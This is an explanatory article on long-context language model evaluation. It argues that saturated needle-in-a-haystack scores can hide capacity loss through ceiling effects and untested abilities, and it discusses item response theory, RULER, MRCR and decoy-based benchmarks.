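# Why near-perfect needle-in-a-haystack scores can hide capacity loss in long-context language models

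## What is the needle-in-a-haystack test, and how did models come to solve it?

The needle-in-a-haystack test checks whether a large language model can find a piece of information in a long text. The tester hides one fact (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack), gives the whole text to the model and asks a question that the model can answer only by using that fact. The test spread in late 2023, when even the strongest models often failed it on long texts. Strong models now pass it almost every time, but developers still cite it, often to support the claim that a cheaper way of running a model has not reduced its quality.

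### Long input and what it costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. In *Our next-generation model*, Google's February 2024 announcement of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that a window of one million tokens can hold over 700,000 words of text or 11 hours of audio. Gemini 1.0 had a window of 32,000 tokens.

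Attention is the part of the model that connects distant pieces of a text. In each layer the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes the information needed at that position, the key describes the information available there, and the value holds the content to pass on. To process a token, the model compares its query q with the key k of each token up to that point, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one:

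weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so a token whose key closely matches the query contributes most of the result. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, and each one is an attention head.

In full attention, the standard design, each token can draw on every earlier token, so long input takes a lot of computing time and memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) sets out these two demands separately. Computing time grows with the square of the length, because the number of query-key pairs does. A text of 131,072 tokens has about 8.6 billion such pairs for each head in each layer, and doubling the text quadruples the number. Memory use grows only in proportion to length,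 but in practice it is often the tighter limit.

The memory goes to the KV cache. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same throughout, so the model stores them and rereads them for each new token instead of computing them afresh. The size of the store is easy to work out. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each layer keeps keys and values for 8 heads, with 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. The leading 2 below stands for one key plus one value:

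2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token

128 KiB × 131,072 tokens = 16 GiB for a full window

The model's own parameters, also at 2 bytes each, take up about 15 GiB. The cache for one user with a full window therefore needs about as much memory as the model itself, and ten such users need ten caches. Long inputs also slow down answers. Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain (2026), in *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation*, put 15,000 words of irrelevant text in front of simple questions. On average over five sampled questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B took about eight times as long to answer as it did without the text.

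Researchers are therefore interested in compute-saving changes, which reduce the computation or memory needed for long input, for instance by deleting part of the cache or letting each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. Anyone proposing such a change has to show that the model keeps its capacity, meaning how much of the information in its input it can find, combine and use across tasks. The needle test seems like a natural way to show this, and researchers used its direct predecessor for the same purpose.

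### From passkeys to needles

Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023), in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers*, proposed a form of attention that takes less compute. They split the input into blocks of 50 tokens, trained a "landmark" token to represent each block, and had the model read only the blocks whose landmarks scored highest. They argued that because attention weights sum to one, only a limited number of keys can have a large weight however long the text is, so a model that fetches just those keys should behave much like one with full attention.

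To show that the method could reach distant text, they used a task that became a standard test, known as passkey retrieval. They made filler by repeating a few short sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") until the text reached the required length. At a random position they inserted a line that stated a pass key, a random number between 1 and 50,000, twice. They began the prompt by telling the model that important information was hidden in the text, and ended it by asking for the key. For each length they tested 50 random keys, and counted an answer as correct if the first whole number in the model's output matched the key.

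The unmodified LLaMA 7B found the key at lengths up to slightly beyond its 2,048-token training length and failed completely after that. The landmark version still found it with high accuracy at 32,000 tokens, although each attention head retrieved only four blocks at a time, totaling 200 ordinary tokens, in addition to the 250-token segment being processed.

That is a large and real difference, between a model that cannot handle the length at all and one that can. The same paper also reports a smaller difference. On English-language books, a small model that Mohtashami and Jaggi trained from scratch predicted the text slightly worse when it fetched two blocks than when it fetched four. At a length of 4,096 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 15.00 with two blocks and 14.72 with four. Fifty searches for a number, each scored right or wrong, would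 probably not detect a loss that small.

The needle test proper dates from November 2023, when the developer Greg Kamradt published the code as *Needle In A Haystack* (2023). Kamradt replaced the repetitive filler with real prose and ran the test over a whole grid of conditions. LOOM-Scope's *NIAH*, the documentation of a later evaluation toolkit, reproduces Kamradt's short instructions. With the scoring filled in, the procedure runs as follows:

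1. Take a body of filler text and cut it to a chosen length. The standard version uses essays by the investor Paul Graham.
2. Insert the needle at a chosen depth, expressed as a percentage of the way through the text. The original needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, on a sunny day, as the best thing to do in San Francisco.
3. Give the text to the model and ask: "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"
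4. Compare the answer with the needle and score it. A second language model can do the grading.
5. Repeat for every combination of length and depth, and plot the scores as a heatmap, with length along one axis, depth along the other and a colour for accuracy.

The heatmap did much to make the test popular because it shows weak regions as patches of a different colour. Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, contain the two heatmaps that drew the most attention. Kamradt tested the 128,000-token version of GPT-4 at 15 document lengths, with the fact placed at 15 depths. At long lengths, recall began to fall when the fact was between 10% and 50% of the way into the document. Most cells in the GPT-4 heatmap came from one run, with a second run at the longer lengths, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single cell.

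Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had a 200,000-token window, was tested on a finer grid of 35 by 35, with GPT-4 as the grader. Its accuracy fell as the text grew, first at about 24,000 tokens and then sharply above about 90,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*. By these figures, more than half of the advertised window was unreliable.

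### The sentence that rescued Claude 2.1

Anthropic replied in December 2023 that the model had mostly found the needle but had not used it in its answer. The company reported that adding one sentence raised Claude 2.1's score from 27% to 98% on its own run of the test. Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, gives the sentence as "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", placed at the start of the model's answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* gives slightly different wording and the same two figures. Both accounts relay Anthropic's measurement, so their agreement confirms only what the company reported.

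The explanation is plausible. Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 on long documents to make fewer unsupported claims, and a single remark about sandwiches in a collection of essays on startups is weak support for an answer. The wrong answers are consistent with this. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims* quotes a typical one, in which the model replied that the essay gave no definitive answer about the most fun thing to do. Also, an extra sentence at the end of a prompt cannot supply a fact that the model has no access to, so if adding the sentence produces the right answer, the model already had access to the fact.

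The 98% somewhat overstated Claude 2.1's performance, but a later, broader test by Anthropic showed that the high score did not depend on one needle. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published in March 2024, reports a test that picked at random from 30 needles and used two haystacks, the Graham essays and a mixture of encyclopedia, legal, financial and medical texts. With a similar priming sentence, Claude 2.1 averaged 94.5% over all lengths and 92.7% at 200,000 tokens.

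So a needle score could change by 71 points without any change to the model's parameters or context window. The score depends both on whether the model can find the fact and on whether it will answer from a sentence that seems out of place. Kamradt's map of Claude 2.1 combined these two effects, and they are hard to separate now because the model may have become less likely to answer from such a sentence as the amount of unrelated text grew.

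### How scores reached the top

These failures soon became rare. In February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the planted text 99% of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens. A month later, Claude 3 Opus averaged 99.4% across Anthropic's tests and 98.3% at 200,000 tokens. When asked about pizza toppings, it quoted the right sentence and added that the sentence looked out of place among essays on programming and startups, and might be a joke or a check on whether it was paying attention. In the document reporting these results, Anthropic warned that the task's contrived nature could become a limitation as models improved.

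By April 2025, models had little room left to improve on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that all three GPT-4.1 models, including the small and cheap "nano" version, retrieved the needle at every position up to a million tokens.

Part of the progress came from changing how models represent position. LLaMA 7B had failed just past its training length because models handle distances between tokens poorly when those distances did not occur in training. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that grows with the position. Slowing the rotation keeps the angles at long distances within the range covered in training. *EntropyLong* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended Llama-3-8B to 128,000 tokens with one such adjustment, followed by further training on 4 billion tokens of long sequences.

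Training data also mattered. Jia and colleagues point out that the common practice of joining short, unrelated documents produces long inputs in which distant text rarely helps the model, so researchers have built long examples in which it does. Some also trained models on the needle test itself, burying facts in distracting text for the model to find. This is a sensible way to teach the skill, but it means that a high score may partly reflect practice on the format. Commercial developers disclose too little about their training to tell how far this applies to their models, though OpenAI states that it trained GPT-4.1 to attend reliably to information across the full million tokens.

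By late 2026, long context windows have become ordinary. 机器之心's *千万token下，比DeepSeek式稀疏注意力再快22倍* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes million-token windows as a former selling point that is now standard, and notes that DeepSeek made that length the default across its official services in April. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists the same window for a model released in June. Rizwan and colleagues remark that the needle test is simple enough for strong models to saturate. Fairly old models also saturate it at moderate lengths. Ponnusamy and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen1.5-14B, both from 2024, retrieved the needle at the start, middle and end of texts of up to 15,000 words.

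Models solved the basic form of the test, which hides one conspicuous fact and asks one direct question about it. Multi-needle tests, which hide several facts, stayed difficult for longer. In March 2024, LangChain's *Multi Needle in a Haystack* showed that GPT-4 retrieved facts near the end of the text but missed those near the beginning. Even a single fact can be hard to find when the surrounding text resembles it. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) gave models transcripts of the US Congress and asked for the exact start and end times of a quoted passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 87% of the time at 500,000 tokens and 84% at 900,000. Many of the errors in the study were off by a single sentence. Every sentence in the transcripts has its own start and end times, which look much like those of the sentences around it, whereas a sentence about a sandwich is easy to distinguish from essays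 on startups.

### What a pass establishes, and the problem it leaves

A model that returns the needle at every length and depth on the grid can reach any part of its window and copy from it. LLaMA 7B could not do this beyond about 2,000 tokens. Passing also means that the model's handling of position works at those distances, the software has not silently cut off part of the input, and whatever the model keeps in memory still includes the needle when the question arrives. For a developer who has just extended a window, a failed needle test is a quick sign that something basic is broken.

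Developers of methods that need less computation rely more heavily on the needle test. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) presents a model with sparse attention, which computes only a selected part of the links between tokens. The company reports near-perfect needle scores at up to 12 million tokens while the model computes 0.13% of those links, and lists that result first among its key features. It supports the claim with a score of 99.12% at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks, eight of which are needle variants. In December 2026, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) again led with reliable retrieval, citing 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, and added scores on tests of reasoning across documents. SubQ 1.1 Small's needle result is impressive as engineering because it shows that the selection mechanism can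 pick out one relevant passage from an enormous text. It doesn't show how much else the model would have done with the other 99.87% of the links.

Perfect needle-test scores can hide large differences between models. The three GPT-4.1 models all had perfect scores at a million tokens, but OpenAI reported scores of 46.3%, 33.3% and 12.0% on a harder retrieval task of the same length, in which the models had to tell apart two near-identical requests.

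The same thing can happen between two versions of one model. Suppose a developer halves the memory a model needs, and its needle score drops from 99.6% to 99.4%. The change may have been harmless, or it may have badly damaged the model's ability to combine facts scattered over a long document without affecting its ability to find a single odd sentence. Either is consistent with the scores, because both versions score so close to 100% that a difference between them has almost no room to appear. This is known as the ceiling effect. It makes the needle test least informative where developers most often rely on it, in comparing a strong unmodified model with a more efficient version.

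## How can a model lose capacity while its score stays near 100%?

The ceiling effect is an old problem in testing people. Doctors often screen for dementia with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test with simple tasks such as giving the date, remembering three words and copying a figure. *Relationship between the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and Mini-mental State Examination* (Trzepacz, Hochstetler and colleagues, 2015) compared it with a harder 30-point test, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, in 618 people. Among the 518 who were healthy or only mildly impaired, 71.4% scored 28 or more on the easier test, but only 18.1% did on the harder one. Scores of 28 to 30 on the easier test corresponded to scores of 23 to 30 on the harder one.

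A wider spread of scores doesn't by itself make a test better at detecting decline, though. In the same data, healthy people outscored the mildly impaired by an average of 1.2 points on the easier test and 2.2 on the harder one. But scores within each group also varied nearly twice as much on the harder test, so relative to that variation, the two tests separated the group averages about equally well. The size of a gap therefore means little unless it is compared with the variation within each group. For questions with right or wrong answers, a short formula gives both the gap and the variation.

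### The item-response curve

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, describe a test question by a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. Their framework, item response theory, underlies exams such as the Graduate Record Examination, and researchers now apply it to language models. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

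where p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the ability of the test-taker and b is the difficulty of the question. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and only the difference between them matters. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The curve is S-shaped: it rises steeply in the middle and flattens out towards 0% and 100%.

Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b, where p/(1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer. A 75% chance, for example, means odds of 3 to 1. Losing one unit of ability divides the odds by e, about 2.7, on any question. How far the score falls depends on where it starts, because the slope of the curve is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so a small loss of ability lowers the score by about 25 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 99%.

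The curve flattens in the same way at the bottom, which produces the floor effect. A model that answers 2% of questions correctly drops to 0.7% after losing one unit of ability. If a model answers none correctly, as LLaMA 7B did on passkeys well beyond its training length, its score on that test can't fall any further, even if it loses more ability.

### The same loss on an easy and a harder task

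Suppose a model scores 99.5% on an easy task, such as the needle test, and 75% on a harder one, and a compute-saving change then lowers its ability by one unit. On the easy task, the odds of a correct answer fall from 199:1 to about 73:1, and the score drops only to 98.7%. On the harder task, the odds fall from 3:1 to about 1.1:1, and the score drops to 52%.

Whether a tester would notice depends on the standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from asking only a limited number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out the usual formulas. If two models with true scores p₁ and p₂ each answer their own sample of n questions, the standard error of the gap between them is

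√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 100 questions per model, the example works out as follows.

| | Easy task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the change | 99.5% | 75% |
| Score after the change | 98.7% | 52% |
| Gap | 0.8 points | 22.5 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 0.6 | 3.4 |

Testers usually treat a gap as real when it exceeds about two standard errors. The gap on the harder task is well above that threshold, while the gap on the easy task is far below it. On the easy task, the damaged model would match or beat the baseline in about 42% of such comparisons, and it has a 26% chance of a perfect score. On the harder task, it would match the baseline less than once in a thousand comparisons.

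Chance variation also shrinks near the ceiling, which partly offsets the smaller gap on an easy test. For a small loss, the gap is roughly the loss multiplied by p(1 − p), while the standard error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The square of their ratio measures the strength of the evidence and is proportional to n × p(1 − p). Statisticians call p(1 − p) the Fisher information of a question, and it is greatest when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability.

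In the worked example, each harder question provides about 30 times as much evidence as an easy one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 70 harder questions per model or about 2,000 easy ones. These figures assume that each model gets a separate sample of questions. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers on each one usually takes fewer questions.

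Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* how much the choice of questions matters. They fitted item-response curves to the results of 102 language models, then tracked another model, OLMo2-7B, as it trained. On 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, its accuracy fluctuated around the same level for the last 30% of training. When they instead chose 500 questions to suit the model's level and estimated its ability from the curves, the estimate kept rising to the end. The random sample had missed an improvement, and it could miss a loss in the same way, because changes in either direction barely affect accuracy where the curve is flat.

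Many other benchmarks have the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the top five scores on each of 60 benchmarks with the variation expected by chance, and classed 29 benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning that the best models were too close together to tell apart. That count depends on a debatable choice to treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. This was meant to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, but it also makes the assumed variation larger. When the full number of questions was used, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

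*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that a large share of individual questions carry almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models. This is partly because the simple calculation treats each question's difficulty as exactly known. Averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty largely avoided the collapse in information, so more questions are probably useful for measuring the strongest models than the simple calculation suggests.

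### What a perfect score leaves open

When a model answers every question correctly, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the score were certain. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the usual 95% interval is also too narrow in general on small tests. With 100 questions, it contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, neither of which shrinks to zero width at a perfect score. For 100 correct answers out of 100, both put the lower limit at about 96%.

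Medicine has a quicker method, the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If the true error rate is x, the chance of seeing no errors in n questions is (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for x gives approximately 3/n. So a model that gets 100 out of 100 could still have an error rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. (The limit is slightly tighter than the Wilson one because the rule puts the whole 5% on one side.)

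On the item-response curve, a fall from 99.5% to 97% is a loss of 1.8 units of ability. The same loss would lower the score on the harder task in the example from 75% to 33%. A perfect score on 100 easy questions does not rule out a loss of this size.

The rule also assumes that each question is an independent trial, which is often untrue of needle tests. Kamradt's grid for GPT-4 had 225 combinations of length and depth, which would bring the limit down to 1.3% if every answer were correct. But every cell used the same needle and the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and adjusts the standard error when questions come in related groups. A grid with one needle has only one group. A perfect score on it shows that the model reliably finds that sentence at different positions, but is little evidence about other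 sentences.

Using more needles helps, but questions that reuse a needle may add less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose 100 questions reuse 10 needles, and the model gets either all the questions about a needle right or all of them wrong. The sample then amounts to 10 trials, and 10 successes out of 10 still allow an error rate of 26%. In practice, answers about the same needle would be less closely linked, but Anthropic's later use of 30 different needles was still an improvement because it reduced this problem.

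### Tasks that need many facts

A small loss can also have a larger effect when a task depends on several facts. For example, a model might have to add up 50 payments mentioned at different points in a long correspondence. If a task needs k facts, the model finds each one independently with probability r, and a single miss makes the answer wrong, the chance of success is r^k. The table shows how this chance changes when r falls from 0.999 to 0.99.

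| Facts needed (k) | Success at r = 0.999 | Success at r = 0.99 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 8.6 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 34.6 |
| 250 | 77.9% | 8.1% | 69.8 |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0 |

With one fact, the change lowers the score by 0.9 points, which is less than one standard error if each model answers 100 questions. With 50 facts, it lowers the score by almost 35 points, or 6.5 standard errors. The gap between the two versions is widest at about 255 facts, then narrows because both approach the lowest possible score.

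The calculation assumes that misses are independent, and they may not be. If the model either finds all 50 facts or misses all of them, perhaps because it has misread the question, its success rate is r, or 99%. If it never misses more than one fact at a time, the 1% miss rates for the 50 facts add up, and success falls to 50%. Independent misses give 61%. So even a tester who knew the single-fact rate exactly could only place the 50-fact score between 50% and 99%.

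Some facts are easier to find than others. A conspicuous needle probably has a higher r, the probability of being found, than an ordinary sentence, and most work depends on finding ordinary sentences. Variation in r also lowers the chance of finding all the facts, because that chance is the product of their probabilities, which for a given average is largest when they are equal.

The formula fits best when every fact is essential and appears only once. Real documents often repeat important facts, a model can sometimes infer a fact it missed, and a summary that omits one point out of 50 is still mostly right. The formula therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will do on long documents in general, but it does show why a rate that looks close enough to perfect for one fact can be far too low for 50.

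### How well the curve fits a language model

The item-response example assumes that all the questions in a test are equally difficult, which can make an easy test look more sensitive to capacity loss than it is. A score of 99.5% could also come from 98 questions that the model never misses and two that it gets right 75% of the time. A one-unit loss would then lower the overall score by only about 0.45 points, roughly half the drop in the example.

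A test with a near-perfect score can still be sensitive to capacity loss if its curve is steep, meaning that performance tends to be all or nothing. Hofmann and colleagues used a version of the formula that multiplies a − b by each question's discrimination, a number that sets the steepness. The example sets this number to 1. If it were 3, the same loss would lower the easy task's score from 99.5% to 91%, a gap of 2.9 standard errors with 100 questions per model. LLaMA 7B's sudden failure on passkeys just past its training length looks like a case of this kind.

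The most doubtful assumption is that a single ability lies behind both tasks. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that, under this assumption, a model with more overall ability must have a higher predicted chance of success on every question. The paper relaxes this assumption by adding a term for how well each model suits each question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends item response theory for analysing AI benchmarks, but considers a related assumption more problematic for some benchmarks, namely that answers to different questions are independent once ability is taken into account.

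There is also some direct evidence against treating a model's performance as a single ability. Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability across six benchmarks and got worse results than with a separate ability for each. Their benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and common sense rather than long input, so this doesn't settle how closely finding a fact is related to combining several, but it makes it risky to assume that the two abilities change together. If they don't, a change that saves compute could weaken a model's ability to combine facts without lowering its needle score.

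### Coarse measurement and wrong measurement

An unchanged needle score can therefore hide a loss for two reasons. The questions may be so easy that damage to the ability they test barely alters the score, or the damage may affect an ability that the test does not use. In both cases the score itself may be accurate. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, a score near the ceiling can reflect real mastery of a task. But we cannot infer from it that everything else is intact.

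Asking more questions helps only when the problem is coarse measurement. In the example, 3,000 easy questions per model should produce about 15 errors before the change and 40 after it, which a tester would notice. If the change damaged an ability that these questions don't test, the tester should expect about 15 errors both before and after, and even 300,000 questions would not reveal the damage.

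A lower score on a harder task doesn't show which problem the needle test had, because both explanations predict it. Running the needle test at a much larger scale can help tell them apart. If the extra errors appear, the test does respond to the damage and was too small to show it. If they don't, the damage probably affects something the test doesn't measure, although the test could also be less steep than the example assumes. Making the needle test harder, for instance by surrounding the needle with similar sentences, is quicker, but the result is harder to interpret because the model must also tell near-duplicates apart.

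Correct answers may also differ in ways that reveal capability but don't affect the score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment on questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions and judged which showed more capability. Its judgments predicted newer models' performance on harder questions with 5.3 times less error than a baseline that used only the saturated scores.

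This method would probably help less with needle tests, because their answers are often a single sentence, which leaves little to compare. In that experiment, much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning and tool use, and removing their ordinary messages made no significant difference. The method was also unreliable when a new type of model appeared. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. A compute-saving change could cause a similar problem if it altered how a model reaches its answers.

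When a test measures the wrong ability, the only remedy is a task that uses the damaged one. The dementia tests show that this task can be hard to identify. Trzepacz and colleagues argue that the easier test detects mild impairment poorly because it is simple and lacks questions on executive function, meaning skills such as planning and switching between tasks. Yet in their data, questions on memory, naming, drawing and orientation helped to separate healthy people from the mildly impaired, while questions on comprehension and executive function did not.

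The study's definition of mild impairment makes it unsafe to conclude from this that coarse measurement was the only problem. To enter the mildly impaired group, people had to show memory loss without significant impairment in other areas. Few of them would have had badly damaged executive function, so the study could hardly show how much a test misses by leaving it out. Similarly, a set of tests that caught every loss from one compute-saving change to a language model may miss losses from the next, if that change weakens an ability the first left intact.

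## What do harder long-context tasks ask for that one hidden fact does not?

Working with long documents takes many abilities besides finding one sentence. In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers described long-context tasks only by input length, and so applied conclusions about one kind of task to very different ones. They proposed describing a task by its scope, the least information needed to solve it, and its dispersion, how hard that information is to find in the text.

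They illustrate this with the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population has small scope and low dispersion, because the answer is one figure in an obvious place. Counting the article's syllables requires the whole text, so the scope is large, but the dispersion is still low because syllables are easy to find. Working out whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy has somewhat higher dispersion, since a reader has to find two separate passages. Explaining what makes the city prominent in the world has both large scope and high dispersion.

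Information is more dispersed when the wording obscures it, when irrelevant text separates its parts, or when the document states it in fewer places. A needle is easy to find even though it appears only once, because its wording stands out and the question repeats much of it. Goldman and colleagues therefore rate needle tests low on both dispersion and scope. They define no unit for either property and admit that their placements are subjective, but later work still uses the terms. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a test of legal search that depends on cross-references, describes its questions as having high dispersion but mostly small scope.

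Scope and dispersion describe the information a task needs. A task can also be hard because of what the model must do with that information or how much it must write.

### The RULER tasks and their 2024 results

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turned the needle test into a family of tasks. A program generates every example, so testers can choose its length and difficulty. The needles pair words with numbers, and the table gives a simplified item for each type of task.

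| Task | Placed in the text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | A number for "river" | That number |
| Multi-key retrieval | Numbers for "river", "stone" and other words | The number for "river" only |
| Multi-value retrieval | Four numbers, all for "river" | All four numbers |
| Multi-query retrieval | One number each for "river", "stone", "lamp" and "glass" | All four numbers |
| Variable tracking | X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, far apart | Every variable equal to 12345 |
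| Common-word extraction | A word list in which ten words occur more often than the rest | Those ten words |
| Frequent-word extraction | Invented words, a few of them much more frequent than most | The three most frequent words |

In multi-key retrieval the extra needles are decoys, and the hardest version fills the haystack with them. The eight retrieval tasks also vary the form of the needle, for instance by replacing the number with a 32-digit code. Two of the 13 tasks are question-answering tasks, which put the paragraph or paragraphs that contain the answer among others from the same collection.

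RULER gives partial credit, so a model that returns three of four numbers scores 75%. This removes the compounding of misses that makes many-fact tasks sensitive to small drops in retrieval. If a model finds each number independently with probability r, its average score is r, however many numbers the question asks for. At r = 0.95, the model would average 95% on four-number questions, but only 81% of its answers would be complete.

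Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on 500 examples per task at each length. The table shows scores for five of them at 128,000 tokens. "Word extraction" is the average score on the two word tasks.

| Model | Single needle | All eight retrieval tasks | Variable tracking | Word extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 84.8% | 99.6% | 79.7% |
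| Yi-34B | 100.0% | 90.2% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 92.6% | 70.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.4% | 48.0% | 79.0% | 70.3% |

These models are old, and the strongest current ones do far better on RULER, but the pattern is still instructive. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.0% on word extraction at 4,000 tokens, so it could do the task when the text was short. At 128,000 tokens, its score had dropped by about 61 points on word extraction but only 0.4 points on the single needle, or two wrong answers in 500.

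That contrast alone doesn't show that the two tasks use different abilities, because the needle questions may have been too easy to reveal a similar loss. Word extraction fell by about four units on the item-response curve. If the needle task had fallen by the same amount, its error rate at 4,000 tokens would have been about 1 in 14,000, and a 500-question test would almost certainly have produced a perfect score there.

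Qwen2-72B is harder to explain this way. It missed the needle 44% of the time, yet scored nearly twice as high as Llama-3.1-8B on word extraction. If a single ability determined both scores, the model that was better at one task would also be better at the other, however steep the curves. Finding a needle and counting words must therefore depend on partly different abilities. The comparison also shows that a needle test can expose a weakness that a more complicated task does not. Qwen2-72B was trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and its needle score was still perfect at that length.

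Yi-34B's wrong answers help explain some of the lower scores. When decoys filled the whole haystack, its accuracy at 256,000 tokens fell by about 40 points, and it often returned a number that appeared near the correct one in the text. On common-word extraction at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its outputs copied the answer from the worked example in the prompt. A needle test requires only copying from the text, so a model that tends to copy can still pass.

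Hsieh and colleagues warn that they could not check whether their artificial tasks represent real ones well, and they recommend RULER as a convenient check of behaviour. They chose tasks on which most models did fairly well at 4,000 tokens, so that any decline with length would be visible.

### Telling the right fact from similar ones

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tests models on claims that readers wrote about books. One weakness it lists for the needle test is that a sentence unrelated to its surroundings is easier to retrieve.

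MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is harder because the needle does not stand out from the surrounding text. In OpenAI's version, the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, with other requests in between. For example, the user might ask for a short poem about rivers eight times, and the model might then have to reproduce the third poem. All eight poems match the question equally well, so the model also has to know their order. The three GPT-4.1 models all had perfect needle scores but scored differently on MRCR, even with only two matching requests.

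Decoys can also resemble the needle without matching the question exactly. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models with a question about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The needle was advice to write every week. One decoy was a college professor's advice to write every day, and another was advice from a high school classmate. One decoy lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

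The test comes from Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less to read. Chroma therefore gains if customers believe that models handle long inputs badly. However, it published the code, and an important strength of the design is that each question and its needle stayed the same while only the amount of surrounding text changed, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a harder question.

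Some of their results are puzzling. Models did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order than when the essays were intact, although one would expect a needle to stand out more in coherent prose. Needles on an unrelated topic were easier to find in Paul Graham's essays, as *One Thousand and One Pairs* would predict, but the needle's topic made little difference in a haystack of scientific papers. The experiment covered only two topics, so it can't establish a general rule, but it does show that the filler affects the score and that two needle tests of the same length may differ in difficulty.

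In practice, decoys usually come from a search tool that gathers documents for the model. In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called HaystackCraft to reproduce this. For each question, they included the Wikipedia articles needed to answer it and filled the remaining space with the articles that a search tool ranked highest for it, drawn from nearly seven million in the English Wikipedia. Keyword search tends to bring in articles that share words with the question, while search by meaning brings in near misses.

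Near-miss documents did more harm across the 15 models. Re-ranking the search results by the links between articles improved performance by up to 44%, so the choice of documents can make the same question much easier or harder at the same context length.

HaystackCraft also has a version in which the model rewrites the search query over several rounds, so an early mistake changes which documents it sees next. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were misled by their own errors when they had to continue for a fixed number of rounds, and most models chose poorly when they could decide when to stop. Li and colleagues found that models generally handled a single round with a long, noisy text better than repeated rounds of reasoning. A needle test uses a fixed text, so it cannot detect errors that build up over rounds.

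### Finding a fact without shared words

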